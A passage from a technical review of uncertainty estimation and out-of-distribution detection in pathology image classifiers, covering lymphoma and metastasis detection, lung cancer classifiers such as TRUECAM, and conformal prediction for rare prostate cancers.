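| One network with ten heads | 0.917 (0.863–0.965) | 28.9% (12.0–46.2%) |

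The multi-head network in the last row is similar to a deep ensemble but needs less computation. Its heads share the layers that turn an image into features, but each has its own output layer and makes its own prediction. One forward pass therefore gives ten predictions, while a deep ensemble needs ten passes.

Heads that learn from the same features and the same images could easily end up as near copies of each other. To prevent this, the researchers used a "meta-loss" that distributes the training signal unevenly. In the usual form of such a loss, the head with the lowest loss on an image gets most of the weight:

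$$L = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{best}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{M-1}\sum_{m \neq \text{best}} \ell_m$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the loss of head $m$ and $M$ is the number of heads. With ten heads and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the best head gets 95% of the weight and each of the others gets about 0.6%. Over many images, each head specialises in the ones on which it was slightly better than the others at the start. Specialised heads can disagree more about tissue that was absent from training.

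The ranking of the methods is less certain than the table suggests, because all the ranges overlap. An earlier version of Linmans and colleagues' abstract gave dropout an AUROC of 0.865, just below the deep ensemble, but the final version ranks dropout above the ensemble. The earlier version also reported a gain of only 0.013 from the meta-loss, from 0.874 to 0.887.

Even the method with the best AUROC would raise many false flags. Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000 slides, 10 of them with lymphoma, and the rates in the table hold for whole slides. At a threshold that catches 95% of lymphomas, the ten-head network would flag 286 of the other 990 slides, about 30 for each lymphoma caught. The deep ensemble would flag 430, or about 45 per lymphoma. Given the range for the ten-head network, its false flags could number from about 120 to 460.

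Later work got better results on lymphoma by modelling the training tissue directly. Sáez-Maldonado, García and colleagues (2025), in *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection*, argue that ordinary whole-slide classifiers cannot recognise unfamiliar tissue because they do not model how the training data are distributed. They added a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the features $x$ of each patch into a short random code $z$ and then rebuilds the features from the code. Training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the features:

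$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p(x|z)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)$$

The first term is high when the rebuilt features match the originals. The second penalises codes that are far from a standard bell curve. The network has learned to rebuild only the kinds of tissue in its training set, so unfamiliar tissue tends to get a low value, which can flag it. After training on Camelyon16 (the Dutch breast cancer slides from the lobular experiment), the method separated slides with diffuse large B-cell lymphoma from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.97. For prostate tissue, the AUROC was 1.00.

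*Diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (2024) also detects anomalies by reconstructing patches. A diffusion model removes artificially added noise from a patch and tends to replace abnormal tissue with more benign-looking tissue, so a large difference between the reconstruction and the original suggests an anomaly. The best AUROCs on two patch-level tests were 0.94 and 0.87, well below those of networks trained with labels.

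High scores in such tests can have causes other than the disease. *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning* describes a classifier that distinguished follicular lymphoma from a benign condition with similar features. When its developers trained it only on slides from their own centre, a threshold on dropout uncertainty rejected at most 10% of predictions on that centre's slides but more than 50% on slides from other centres, which use different staining protocols. If a laboratory's lymphoma slides differ from the training slides in stain or scanner, a high uncertainty score may reflect that difference, so the right comparison would be with healthy lymph nodes from the same laboratory.

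### Metastases from other organs

A lymph node can also contain a metastasis from an organ that the training set did not cover. In *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?*, Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues (2020) developed breast cancer detectors on 372 slides from six sites and tested them on two such cancers. Colon adenocarcinoma is a gland-forming cancer, like most breast cancers. Squamous cell carcinoma of the head and neck arises from flat lining cells and can look quite different.

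The detectors performed better on the squamous tumours than on the colon tumours. A single network classified 94.3% of patches correctly on breast cancer slides from a new hospital, 89.3% on the squamous slides and 79.0% on the colon slides. Its expected calibration error rose from 2.1 percentage points on those breast slides to 11.8 on the colon slides, so its confidence did not fall by the same amount as its accuracy.

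The researchers compared the plain softmax score with a deep ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout and a method called mixup. Mixup trains one network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

A blend of 70% tumour patch and 30% healthy patch has a target score of 0.7. This discourages the network from giving extreme scores to images that lie between its training examples.

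| Method | AUROC for errors on colon slides | AUROC for squamous tumour as unfamiliar | Familiar patches flagged at 95% detection of squamous tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.767 | 0.641 | 97.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.786 | 0.732 | 92.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.772 | 0.598 | 99.3% |
| Mixup | 0.715 | 0.863 | 47.5% |

The deep ensemble did best on colon cancer, where mixup came last, but mixup did best on squamous cancer. The type of cancer may not be the only reason for this difference, because the researchers measured misprediction detection on the colon slides and out-of-distribution detection on the squamous slides.

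The last column shows that most of these scores would be of little help to a laboratory. Catching 95% of the squamous tumour by flagging patches at random would mean flagging 95% of the familiar patches too. The single network and dropout flagged more familiar patches than that, and the ensemble flagged only slightly fewer.

Mixup did much better, with an AUROC of 0.863, but this may overstate how well it detects an unfamiliar cancer. The squamous patches all showed tumour and came from one hospital, while the familiar patches came from another hospital and included healthy tissue. A score that was higher on tumour than on healthy tissue, or higher on patches from the first hospital, would also have produced a good AUROC.

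Thagaard and colleagues suspected that many squamous tumours look too much like adenocarcinoma for the models to flag them as unfamiliar. They repeated the test with only the five slides of well-differentiated tumours, whose cells keep more of the features of normal squamous tissue. The ensemble's AUROC rose from 0.732 to 0.816, which fits this explanation, although five slides is a very small sample. The AUROC for mixup hardly changed, at 0.865.

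Failing to flag a squamous metastasis does less harm than failing to flag a lymphoma, because "tumour" is still the right answer for the metastasis. But a doctor who learns only that a breast cancer patient has tumour in a lymph node may assume it came from the breast, when it could be the first sign of a second cancer. Thagaard and colleagues considered uncertainty estimates reliable for the organ and cancer in the training set, but warned that users "should not expect current methods to alarm novel abnormalities".

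### Comparing the methods

Two larger comparisons have since tested whether one method is better overall. In *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift* (2022), Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues trained breast metastasis detectors on slides from some of the five Dutch clinics in the Camelyon17 collection and tested them on slides from the others. They rejected increasing shares of the most uncertain patches, measured accuracy on the rest each time, and averaged it over all rejection rates.

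Rejection reliably raised accuracy for every method. The researchers concluded that ensembles were generally better and that no other method had a systematic advantage, but the differences were small. When the new clinics used a familiar type of scanner, a single network averaged 0.938, a plain deep ensemble 0.935 and an ensemble of dropout networks 0.949. The single network's average varied by about 0.009 between training runs, nearly as much as the gap to the best method. The experiment supports using uncertainty when a detector moves to a new hospital, but it did not test cancers absent from training, because all of the patches were healthy tissue or breast cancer.

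*Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (Falkahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2024), a benchmark presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI, tested classes absent from training. It used one public dataset of eight breast tumour types, four benign and four malignant, and another of nine tissue types from colorectal slides. Falkahkheirkhah and Bhargava left two or three classes out of training and measured whether each method gave them higher scores than the remaining classes. They rotated the omitted classes and repeated each experiment ten times.

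The most reliable method for omitted classes was one called ViM, which combines features and raw scores:

$$s = \alpha\,\lVert h_{\perp}\rVert - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The features of training images vary mainly along certain directions, and $h_\perp$ is the part of a new image's features that lies outside them. The second term uses the size of the raw scores $z_k$, which softmax discards. In the earlier softmax example, the logarithm is 6.0 for the raw scores (6, 1, 0) and −2.0 for (−2, −7, −8), so the weaker evidence raises $s$ by 8. The constant $\alpha$ puts the two terms on a comparable scale.

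Even ViM was not the best method in every test. With one version of the network, it had the highest AUROC on the breast tumours (0.811, compared with 0.728 for the softmax score), but a method that measures the distance to the nearest training images did slightly better on the colorectal tissues (0.921, compared with 0.914 for ViM and 0.818 for softmax). With another network, the entropy of an ensemble was best on the colorectal tissues. When the classifier started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs, ViM's AUROC on the breast tumours fell to 0.486, slightly worse than guessing. That classifier was right on only 44% of the familiar images, so its features were probably too poor for any distance measure to be useful.

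The best method also depended on the kind of failure. The softmax score and ensemble entropy tended to do best at detecting errors on blurred, recoloured or otherwise degraded images of known classes. Oh and colleagues found that ViM and the softmax score together matched or exceeded an ensemble of four networks, using a fraction of the compute. *Uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in computational histopathology* (Goetz, 2022) also reports that a distance-based method outperformed the common ones.

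Mutual information often detected omitted classes less well than predictive entropy did, contrary to the theory of epistemic uncertainty. A likely reason is that the networks gave the same wrong answers, as they probably did in the lobular experiment.

Researchers disagree about how far these test cases are from the training data. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues call lymphoma near, because the slides show the same organ as the training set. Oh and colleagues criticise earlier pathology tests, including a 2023 follow-up by Linmans's group on diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, for using some cases so far from the training data that they were easy to spot. Their own benchmark includes both near and far cases. One omitted colorectal class is empty slide background, which is very far, while muscle and the connective tissue around a tumour have a similar fibrous structure.

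The organ is a poor guide to how hard an unfamiliar cancer is to detect. Squamous cancer came from a different organ and cell type, but three of the four methods barely detected it as unfamiliar. Oh and colleagues expected lobular carcinoma to be easy to detect in breast tissue because it looks so different from the other types, whereas in lymph nodes it resembles the healthy background. In the benchmark, AUROCs were mostly lower for the breast tumours than for the colorectal tissues, which suggests that an unfamiliar tumour among other tumours is harder to detect than an unfamiliar kind of tissue.

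### UPATHLN, a detector for many cancers

The detectors described so far were trained only on breast cancer. A newer approach is to train on several cancers and add a separate check for cancers absent from training. Wang, Chen and colleagues took this approach with UPATHLN, described in *High-sensitivity pan-cancer AI assessment of lymph node metastasis via uncertainty quantification* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). They designed it to prevent "overconfident errors" on rare tumour variants, and developed and tested it on 26,229 lymph nodes from patients with cancers of 14 organs.

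Zuraw explains the mechanism in *UPATHLN*, a podcast episode about the paper from April 2026. One network locates the lymph nodes on a slide and another removes the surrounding fat. UNI, a foundation model pretrained on more than 100,000 slides, then extracts features at two magnifications, and a classifier uses them to predict whether a region contains tumour. The researchers froze this classifier and trained a separate module to predict its loss from the same features.

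The loss depends on the correct label, which is unknown for a new patient, so the module estimates the loss from the appearance of the tissue. This estimate can flag errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. If a tumour region gets a tumour score of 0.05, the softmax score indicates high confidence that the region is healthy, but the actual loss is 3.0. A module that has learned from similar errors can predict a high loss and flag the region. It has no such examples for a cancer that is absent from training. If the features of that cancer look like those of healthy tissue, the module will predict a low loss and miss the error.

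According to Zuraw, the classifier alone missed 60 metastases in an independent test on more than 16,000 lymph nodes. If one node in ten contained cancer, the classifier's sensitivity would be about 96%. The module flagged all 60 missed metastases. Wang and colleagues call this a "conditional sensitivity" of 100%, because a flag helps only if the reviewing pathologist then finds the tumour.

Pathologists would still have to review the 26.8% of healthy nodes that the module flagged or the classifier wrongly labeled cancerous. Random flags on 26.8% of nodes would have caught only about 16 of the 60 missed metastases, so the module clearly detects the classifier's errors better than chance. But catching all 60 does not prove that it would catch every error. Even if the misses were independent, a module that failed on 5% of them would have a nearly 5% chance of catching all 60.

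The evidence on absent cancers comes from metastases of cancers in seven organs that the researchers held out of training, including the thyroid, pancreas, bile duct, kidney, prostate and penis. The system detected or flagged every metastasis from these organs. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of them the classifier missed on its own. If it missed 12, for example, flagging all 12 would still be compatible with a module that fails to flag about a fifth of such errors.

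Most of these cancers probably did not look new, even though the classifier was not trained on them. Tumours of the pancreas and bile duct are usually adenocarcinomas, like many tumours of other organs, and prostate cancer is among the most common cancers in men. The slides used to pretrain UNI may also have included tumours from some of the held-out organs, though without diagnoses. The module flagged only about 5% to 10% of nodes for most of these organs, which suggests that the cancers resembled tissue in the training data. Flagging cancer from a held-out organ is also a different test from flagging a rare variant, such as an unusual subtype of a cancer in the training set.

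Penile cancer is the rarest of the cancers from the six named organs, and its flag rate was much higher, at 30.2%. Zuraw attributes this to the tumour's complex and atypical appearance. However, the classifier's false positive rate for these patients also rose to 20%. False positives occur in nodes without tumour, so something about the healthy nodes or the slides must also have been unfamiliar. Penile cancer usually spreads first to the groin, where lymph nodes can look different from those in the armpit or chest.

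Nodes from lung cancer patients had an even higher flag rate, 32.6%, although lung cancer is common. The main cause was soot-like pigment that collects in the lymph nodes of smokers and people who breathe polluted air. The module therefore flags harmless oddities as well as rare tumours, so a high flag rate alone does not show that it has detected a new cancer. Lymphoma would be a harder test than tumours from any of the held-out organs because, unlike them, it does not fit the label "metastasis".

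## A two-type lung cancer classifier shown other tumours

Classifiers that distinguish types of lung cancer also have trouble with tumours that fit none of their labels, as a lymph node detector does with lymphoma. Most lung cancers are either gland-forming adenocarcinomas or squamous cell carcinomas. The two need different treatment, so several groups have trained networks to tell them apart. A network with only these two outputs must label every other tumour as one of the two.

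### From dropout to a confident slide

Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, trained a two-type network on 941 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public US collection. About half of the slides showed each type. The researchers wanted to report only those slides on which the network was likely to be right, and to flag the rest. Their method has four steps:

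1. The network makes 30 predictions for each patch, each time with a random tenth of the units in its last two hidden layers switched off. The mean of the 30 is the patch's score, from 0 for adenocarcinoma to 1 for squamous carcinoma. Their standard deviation is the patch's uncertainty.
2. A threshold on this uncertainty separates confident patches from uncertain ones.
3. The slide's score is the mean score of its confident patches, and the slide's uncertainty is the mean uncertainty of the same patches.
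4. A second threshold on the slide's uncertainty decides whether to report the slide or flag it.

Both thresholds maximise Youden's index:

$$J(\theta) = \mathrm{Se}(\theta) + \mathrm{Sp}(\theta) - 1$$

Se is the share of wrong predictions with uncertainty above the threshold $\theta$, and Sp is the share of right predictions with uncertainty below it. The index is 0 for a useless threshold and 1 for a perfect one.

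Finding the best threshold requires the correct labels. Earlier pathology studies chose their thresholds knowing the uncertainty scores in the validation slides, which makes the results look better than they would be on new patients. Dolezal and colleagues avoided this with nested cross-validation. They set some slides aside for validation, divided the training slides into five parts, and found the best thresholds on each part with a network trained on the other four. They then applied the lowest of the five patch thresholds and the highest of the five slide thresholds, unchanged, to the validation slides.

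The method worked well on lung cancers from other sources. In the collection of the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC), which also comes from many hospitals, an ordinary network was right for 85.3% of patients, and the confident predictions were right for 97.5%. On slides from the Mayo Clinic, the figures were 94.1% and 100%. But a pathologist would have to take over roughly a quarter of the cases.

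The benefit disappeared when one of the two types was much scarcer than the other. With three times as many slides of one type as of the other, confident predictions still had a higher AUROC than ordinary ones, provided the training set had at least 200 slides. With ten times as many, they did not. The largest of the ten-to-one experiments had only 26 slides of the scarcer type for both training and threshold setting, so Dolezal and colleagues could not tell whether the imbalance or the small number of slides was the cause. Either way, a method that learns its thresholds from past errors needs enough examples of a rare cancer to include some that the classifier gets wrong.

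### Confident labels for tumours from other organs

Dolezal and colleagues then ran the network on 7,171 slides of cancers from outside the lung. The table combines their counts.

| Cancers from other organs | Slides | Flagged | Confidently given one of the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squamous cell carcinomas | 700 | 238 (34.0%) | 462 (66.0%) |
| Adenocarcinomas | 2,456 | 998 (40.6%) | 1,458 (59.4%) |
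| All other types | 4,015 | 3,153 (78.5%) | 862 (21.5%) |
| Total | 7,171 | 4,389 (61.2%) | 2,782 (38.8%) |

For the first two groups, the researchers counted a prediction as correct if it named the right cell type, whatever the organ. By this standard, the confident predictions were 99.8% accurate on squamous carcinomas and 95.2% on adenocarcinomas. A network without uncertainty estimates had reached 76.3% on the adenocarcinomas. The researchers concluded that their thresholds remain reliable on cancers from other organs.

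Neither label is correct for the third group, so every confident label in it is an unflagged error. *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* later pointed out that 21.5% of these slides received a confident lung cancer label. The original counts confirm this, with 412 slides labelled squamous carcinoma and 450 labelled adenocarcinoma, or 862 of 4,015. Dolezal and colleagues had listed the problem among their limitations.

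The two readings are compatible because they apply to different uses of the classifier. If a doctor already knows that the tumour is an adenocarcinoma or a squamous carcinoma, the confident predictions are trustworthy. If the doctor also wants a warning when the tumour is not a lung cancer, all the rows matter, and nearly four in ten slides produced no warning. Even a correct cell type can mislead, because it does not show where the cancer began.

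The network flagged tumours more often the less they resembled its training classes. It flagged about a quarter of lung cancers, 34% to 41% of cancers of the same cell types from other organs, and 78.5% of other cancers. A tumour type absent from training can therefore be flagged only somewhat more often than a familiar one if it closely resembles the training classes.

Part of the weakness comes from the method's third step, which ignores uncertain patches. If 950 of a slide's 1,000 patches are uncertain, the method discards them and judges the slide by the other 50. This makes sense for a known cancer, because most slides also contain normal tissue and inflammation, which carry no information about the type. When pathologists reviewed one cluster of uncertain patches, all the patches looked benign. But in a slide of an unknown tumour, the discarded patches may be the best evidence that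 the tumour is neither of the two types.

Dropout was much better at detecting ambiguity between the two known types. The researchers generated artificial images halfway between adenocarcinoma and squamous carcinoma, and the network was confident on at most 0.8% of the artificial slides. The comparison with 21.5% is not entirely fair, because the network was also trained on such slides, with random labels, so it could learn that these images have no reliable label. It could not learn this about tumours it had never seen.

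The 30 predictions for a patch also all start from the same features, because dropout affects only the last layers. If the features of an unknown tumour match those of an adenocarcinoma, the predictions will agree on the wrong label.

### How a network can keep track of distance

Features can coincide even when the images look very different, because training rewards a network only for separating its classes. Suppose a simplified network measures two properties of a patch, how squamous the cells look ($a$) and how much dark pigment they contain ($b$), and combines them into one feature:

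$$h = w_a a + w_b b$$

Pigment does not help distinguish the two lung cancers, so training may leave $w_b$ near 0. A heavily pigmented melanoma can then get the same feature as an unpigmented adenocarcinoma, and no later layer can recover the difference. Researchers call this feature collapse.

TRUECAM, a system for the same two lung cancers, is designed to prevent it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues first described the system in a 2025 preprint, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*. In the journal version, published under the same title in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026, they tested it on a different set of unfamiliar slides.

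The system uses a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, which makes two changes to an ordinary network. The first, spectral normalisation, limits how far each layer can stretch distances. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, and the spectral norm $\lambda$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen any input. Whenever $\lambda$ exceeds a limit $c$ during training, the method shrinks the weights to $cW/\lambda$. The goal is that the features $h$ of any two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ satisfy

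$$L_1 \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

with positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The upper bound stops a tiny change in the image from causing a large change in the features. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, because images that are far apart must keep different features.

However, a limit on stretching secures only the upper bound. The lower bound follows if each layer adds a change $g$ to its input instead of replacing the input altogether. If $g$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $c < 1$, it can cancel only part of the original distance:

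$$\lVert x_1 + g(x_1) - x_2 - g(x_2) \rVert \;\ge\; (1-c)\,\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

Inception-v3, the image network in the main TRUECAM experiments, does not have such additive layers, so it is not mathematically guaranteed to preserve distances. Only tests can show whether it preserves them well enough.

The second change replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty depends on the distance to the training images. It measures the similarity of two images as

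$$K = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert^2\right)$$

$K$ is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With a single training image and no noise, the variance of the raw score for a new image is $1 - K^2$, which is 0 at a distance of 0, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and more than 0.99 at a distance of 3. With many training images, the variance is low close to them and approaches its maximum far from all of them. An ordinary last layer lacks this property. The Gaussian process also needs only one pass per patch, which made it about five times as fast as dropout in the TRUECAM experiments.

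### What TRUECAM adds for known cancers

TRUECAM combines this network with a patch filter and conformal prediction. To build the filter, Zhang and colleagues sorted the training patches into three clusters by their features. One cluster came mostly from adenocarcinoma slides, one mostly from squamous slides, and the third from a mixture of both. They removed the mixed cluster, which held two-thirds of all patches, and trained a new network on the rest. Patient-level accuracy rose by 2.83% on TCGA and 8.05% on CPTAC, while removing the same number of patches at random lowered it. Conformal prediction then gives each patient one label or, in doubtful cases, both, and giving both counts as an abstention.

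The experiments used 1,306 CPTAC slides and the same 941 TCGA slides as Dolezal and colleagues. TRUECAM cut the error rate on TCGA by 72.0% with Inception-v3 and a target of 95% coverage (the share of patients whose label set contains the correct type). In a test group of 89 patients, wrong diagnoses fell from 14 to fewer than 4, and the system abstained on about 15 patients.

At 99% coverage, errors fell by 93.8%, to about one in the whole group, but the system abstained far more often. Zhang and colleagues report that at this target, the system without its patch filter gave a single correct label to 7 more TCGA patients than dropout did, an increase of 23.4%. This implies that about 37 of the 89 patients got a single correct label. The filter did not raise that number, so the system must have abstained on more than half of the patients. For CPTAC, the same calculation gives about 66 of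 316 patients, although there the filter did raise the number.

The 72.0% also reflects a weak starting point, since Inception-v3 alone was right for only 84.3% of patients. A classifier built on UNI, the foundation model that UPATHLN also uses, was right for about 93%. Without abstentions, TRUECAM reduced that classifier's errors by only about 10%.

The journal version adds 3,123 slides from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong, 2,645 of adenocarcinoma and 478 of squamous carcinoma. Classifiers based on foundation models did better with TRUECAM than without it in 15 of 16 comparisons, and used on average 40% fewer patches. TRUECAM also improved Inception-v3's results, using 38% fewer patches. But Zhang and colleagues trained these classifiers on slides from the same hospital, so the results show that the method works on another population but don't show that a classifier trained elsewhere could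 be used there safely. The slides also contained only the two cancer types the classifiers were trained to recognise.

The researchers tested rarer cancer types only as classes included in the training data, in a task with 46 cancer types from many organs. Across this task and four smaller ones, TRUECAM improved the results of foundation models in 65 of 80 comparisons and lowered the balanced error rate, which gives every class equal weight, by 6.8% on average. Such an average can improve even if the results for a particular rare class get worse.

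### Detecting slides that do not belong

The coverage guarantee holds only if new patients resemble those whose slides set the thresholds. When Zhang and colleagues mixed lung cancer patients with an equal number of patients who had other cancers, coverage fell from the intended 95% to 47.8%. A drop to about half of 95% is expected, because no set of lung cancer labels can contain the right diagnosis for the other half of the patients. TRUECAM therefore checks whether each case is unfamiliar before it makes a diagnosis.

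The preprint and the journal version tested this check on different material:

| | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar slides | 698 slides of other cancers | 218 slides of normal lung tissue |
| AUROC with Inception-v3 | 0.949 | 0.960 |
| AUROC with UNI | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| AUROC with CONCH, another foundation model | 0.984 | 0.993 |
| Lung cancers wrongly flagged, with Inception-v3 | 39% when catching 99% of unfamiliar cases | 13.1% when catching 98% |

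Only the preprint's figures are for unfamiliar tumours. Someone could realistically give the classifier a slide of normal lung tissue by mistake, and Zhang and colleagues consider this a hard case because the tissue shares many features with lung cancer slides. But normal tissue contains no tumour, so the journal version's higher AUROCs do not mean that the system became better at recognising unknown cancers.

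The preprint's 698 slides came from 631 patients, of whom 412 had bladder cancer, 92 adrenal cancer, 70 melanoma of the eye and 57 carcinosarcoma of the uterus. The researchers chose bladder cancer partly because its aggressive forms can closely resemble poorly differentiated lung cancer. The overall AUROC therefore combines these difficult cases with eye melanomas, which look very different from lung cancer.

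At a threshold where 95% of flags were correct, the Inception-v3 version caught 92.9% of the other cancers. However, the test included 631 patients with other cancers and only 189 with lung cancer. If the calculation used all of these patients, the classifier falsely flagged about 31 of the 189 lung cancer patients (16%). In a laboratory where one tumour in 100 comes from another organ, the same rates would produce about 17 false flags for every correct one.

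Distance awareness accounts for only part of the result. In the preprint, an ordinary Inception-v3 had an AUROC of 0.876. Dropout had 0.884, though with five passes per patch instead of the 30 that Dolezal and colleagues used. The Gaussian process raised the AUROC to 0.898, and adding the patch filter raised it to 0.949. All four values come from a score based on class probabilities. In the journal version, the Gaussian process's own uncertainty, which directly reflects distance, did worse with Inception-v3, at 0.910 compared with 0.960 for the probability score.

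With foundation models, the order reversed, and distance-based uncertainty did better than probability scores. In the preprint, CONCH's distance-based uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.984 on the other cancers, compared with 0.750 for its probability score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distance is informative only when the features are rich enough to describe what makes a tumour different. This is consistent with the earlier benchmark of omitted tissue classes, in which the distance-based method ViM performed worse than chance with poor features.

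Some unfamiliar cases always go undetected, so TRUECAM also lowers its threshold for abstaining until coverage returns to the target on a calibration set that includes unfamiliar cases. This kept coverage near 95% even as the share of other cancers grew, but it led to more abstentions. The adjustment depends on which unfamiliar cases are in the calibration set, so if those are mostly bladder cancers, coverage isn't guaranteed for a rare lung tumour that is harder to detect as unfamiliar.

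### Rare tumours of the lung itself

A hospital rarely needs a neural network to detect that a slide comes from the bladder or the eye, because the organ is on the request form. The check would be more useful for a tumour that has spread to the lung, where the form may list only the lung. However, the test slides were not collected to represent that situation. In a slide of a bladder tumour, the surrounding bladder tissue may help the classifier flag the slide, a clue that is missing when a metastasis is surrounded by lung tissue.

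Rare cancers that begin in the lung are even harder to flag, because they come from the same organ as the cancers in the training data and can share features with a common type. Adenosquamous carcinoma contains both glandular and squamous areas, each making up at least a tenth of the tumour. Large-cell neuroendocrine carcinoma can resemble a poorly differentiated adenocarcinoma or squamous carcinoma, and pathologists confirm it with additional stains. Dolezal and colleagues removed adenosquamous tumours from all their lung datasets, and the unfamiliar slides in both TRUECAM tests included neither of these rare cancers.

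Fayjie, Borah and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning for Lung Carcinoma Classification*, tested smaller differences within lung cancer. They trained networks to distinguish lung adenocarcinoma from normal tissue and tested them on squamous carcinoma and on 46 slides of adenocarcinoma sorted into five growth patterns. They compared an ordinary network, dropout, a deep ensemble and a few-shot method, which receives five labelled examples of each new class. AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.98 for squamous carcinoma but only 0.56 to 0.63 for the growth patterns.

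These AUROCs probably describe classification, although the paper presents them as results for both classification and out-of-distribution detection. If they measured how well entropy reveals unfamiliar slides, they should have been higher for the growth patterns than for squamous carcinoma, because average entropy was higher on the growth patterns for all four methods. With the ensemble, for example, it was 0.59 on the growth patterns, 0.39 on squamous carcinoma and 0.03 on familiar images. The AUROCs therefore probably don't show that uncertainty detects a distinct cancer type but misses a subtle variant.

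The networks had also trained on small cropped images, but the growth-pattern images were whole slides, as Fayjie and colleagues acknowledge. That difference alone could have lowered accuracy and raised entropy. The study is therefore weak evidence about near tumours, and the growth patterns are common variants of adenocarcinoma, not rare cancers.

To see how the formulas treat adenosquamous carcinoma, suppose a network gives every glandular patch a score of 0.02 and every squamous patch a score of 0.98, and that these scores vary by only 0.01 across 30 dropout passes. The table shows the resulting slide scores. TRUECAM's probability score is one minus the average of the highest class probabilities.

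| Tumour | Mean patch score | Dropout uncertainty of the slide | TRUECAM's probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure adenocarcinoma | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 90% glandular, 10% squamous | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 50% glandular, 50% squamous | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Neither uncertainty score distinguishes the mixed tumours from the pure one, because both average the uncertainty of individual patches and every patch here has low uncertainty. Dolezal and colleagues' method would rate the evenly mixed tumour as high-confidence, even though the tumour's mean score is exactly halfway between the two types. TRUECAM's conformal step uses the mean score, so it would probably abstain on this tumour. But the tumour with 10% squamous tissue has an adenocarcinoma score of 0.88, which could be high enough for a single label. A measure of disagreement between patches, like the one in Shen and colleagues'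 confidence score, would suit this cancer better.

Large-cell neuroendocrine carcinoma poses a different problem because it may have no patches that clearly belong to either type. A distance-based score should suit this case if the features capture what is unusual about the tumour. However, TRUECAM concentrates on patches that help separate the two known types. In two example slides that a pathologist reviewed, it gave little weight to poorly differentiated areas, which lack clear signs of either type. Such areas could make up most of a large-cell neuroendocrine carcinoma, in which case a few patches that happen to resemble a common type would decide the label. PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university that led the project, envisages the system handling clear-cut cases and passing uncertain ones to pathologists, so a rare tumour that the network classifies with low uncertainty might miss that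 review.

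## Rare prostate cancers and prediction sets with a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction, which TRUECAM uses for its label sets, lets the user choose an error rate. Under certain conditions, the sets omit the correct label no more often than the chosen rate. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to prostate biopsies, thin cores of tissue that pathologists examine for cancer. The tests included 71 biopsies with rare types of prostate cancer.

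### How a prediction set is built

Conformal prediction works on top of a finished classifier, in four steps:

1. Developers set aside a calibration set of $n$ labelled cases that the classifier did not see in training.
2. They give each calibration case a nonconformity score, which is high when the classifier's output fits the correct label poorly. A common choice is $s = 1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax score of the correct label $y$.
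3. For a new case, the program tries each label in turn. It computes the score $s_{\text{new}}$ that the case would have if that label were correct, and turns it into a p-value:

$$P = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

4. The program keeps every label whose p-value is above the chosen error rate $\alpha$. The labels it keeps form the prediction set.

Suppose the calibration set has 99 biopsies, and a new biopsy gets a softmax score of 0.90 for "benign" and 0.10 for "cancer". The nonconformity scores are then 0.10 for "benign" and 0.90 for "cancer". If 4 of the 99 calibration scores are at least 0.90, the p-value for "cancer" is 5/100, or 0.05. If 29 are at least 0.10, the p-value for "benign" is 30/100, or 0.30. At an error rate of 5%, the program drops "cancer" and reports "benign". At 1%, it keeps both labels, which in effect flags the biopsy as uncertain.

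The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new biopsy comes from the same source as the calibration biopsies, the score for its correct label is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the program drops the correct label only if that score is among the five highest, which has a probability of 5%. This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The guarantee holds even for an inaccurate classifier, which has many high calibration scores and so produces larger sets rather than more errors.

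### One guarantee for each class

The 5% in this example is an average over all patients, so the error rate in a small class can be much higher. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) aimed for 90% of their prediction sets for everyday photographs to contain the correct label. Overall, 89.8% did, but the rate was 99.2% for flamingos and only 50.8% for water jugs.

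In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) saw the same pattern in images of seven skin conditions. Coverage met the target overall, but it was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for the other six classes, including melanoma.

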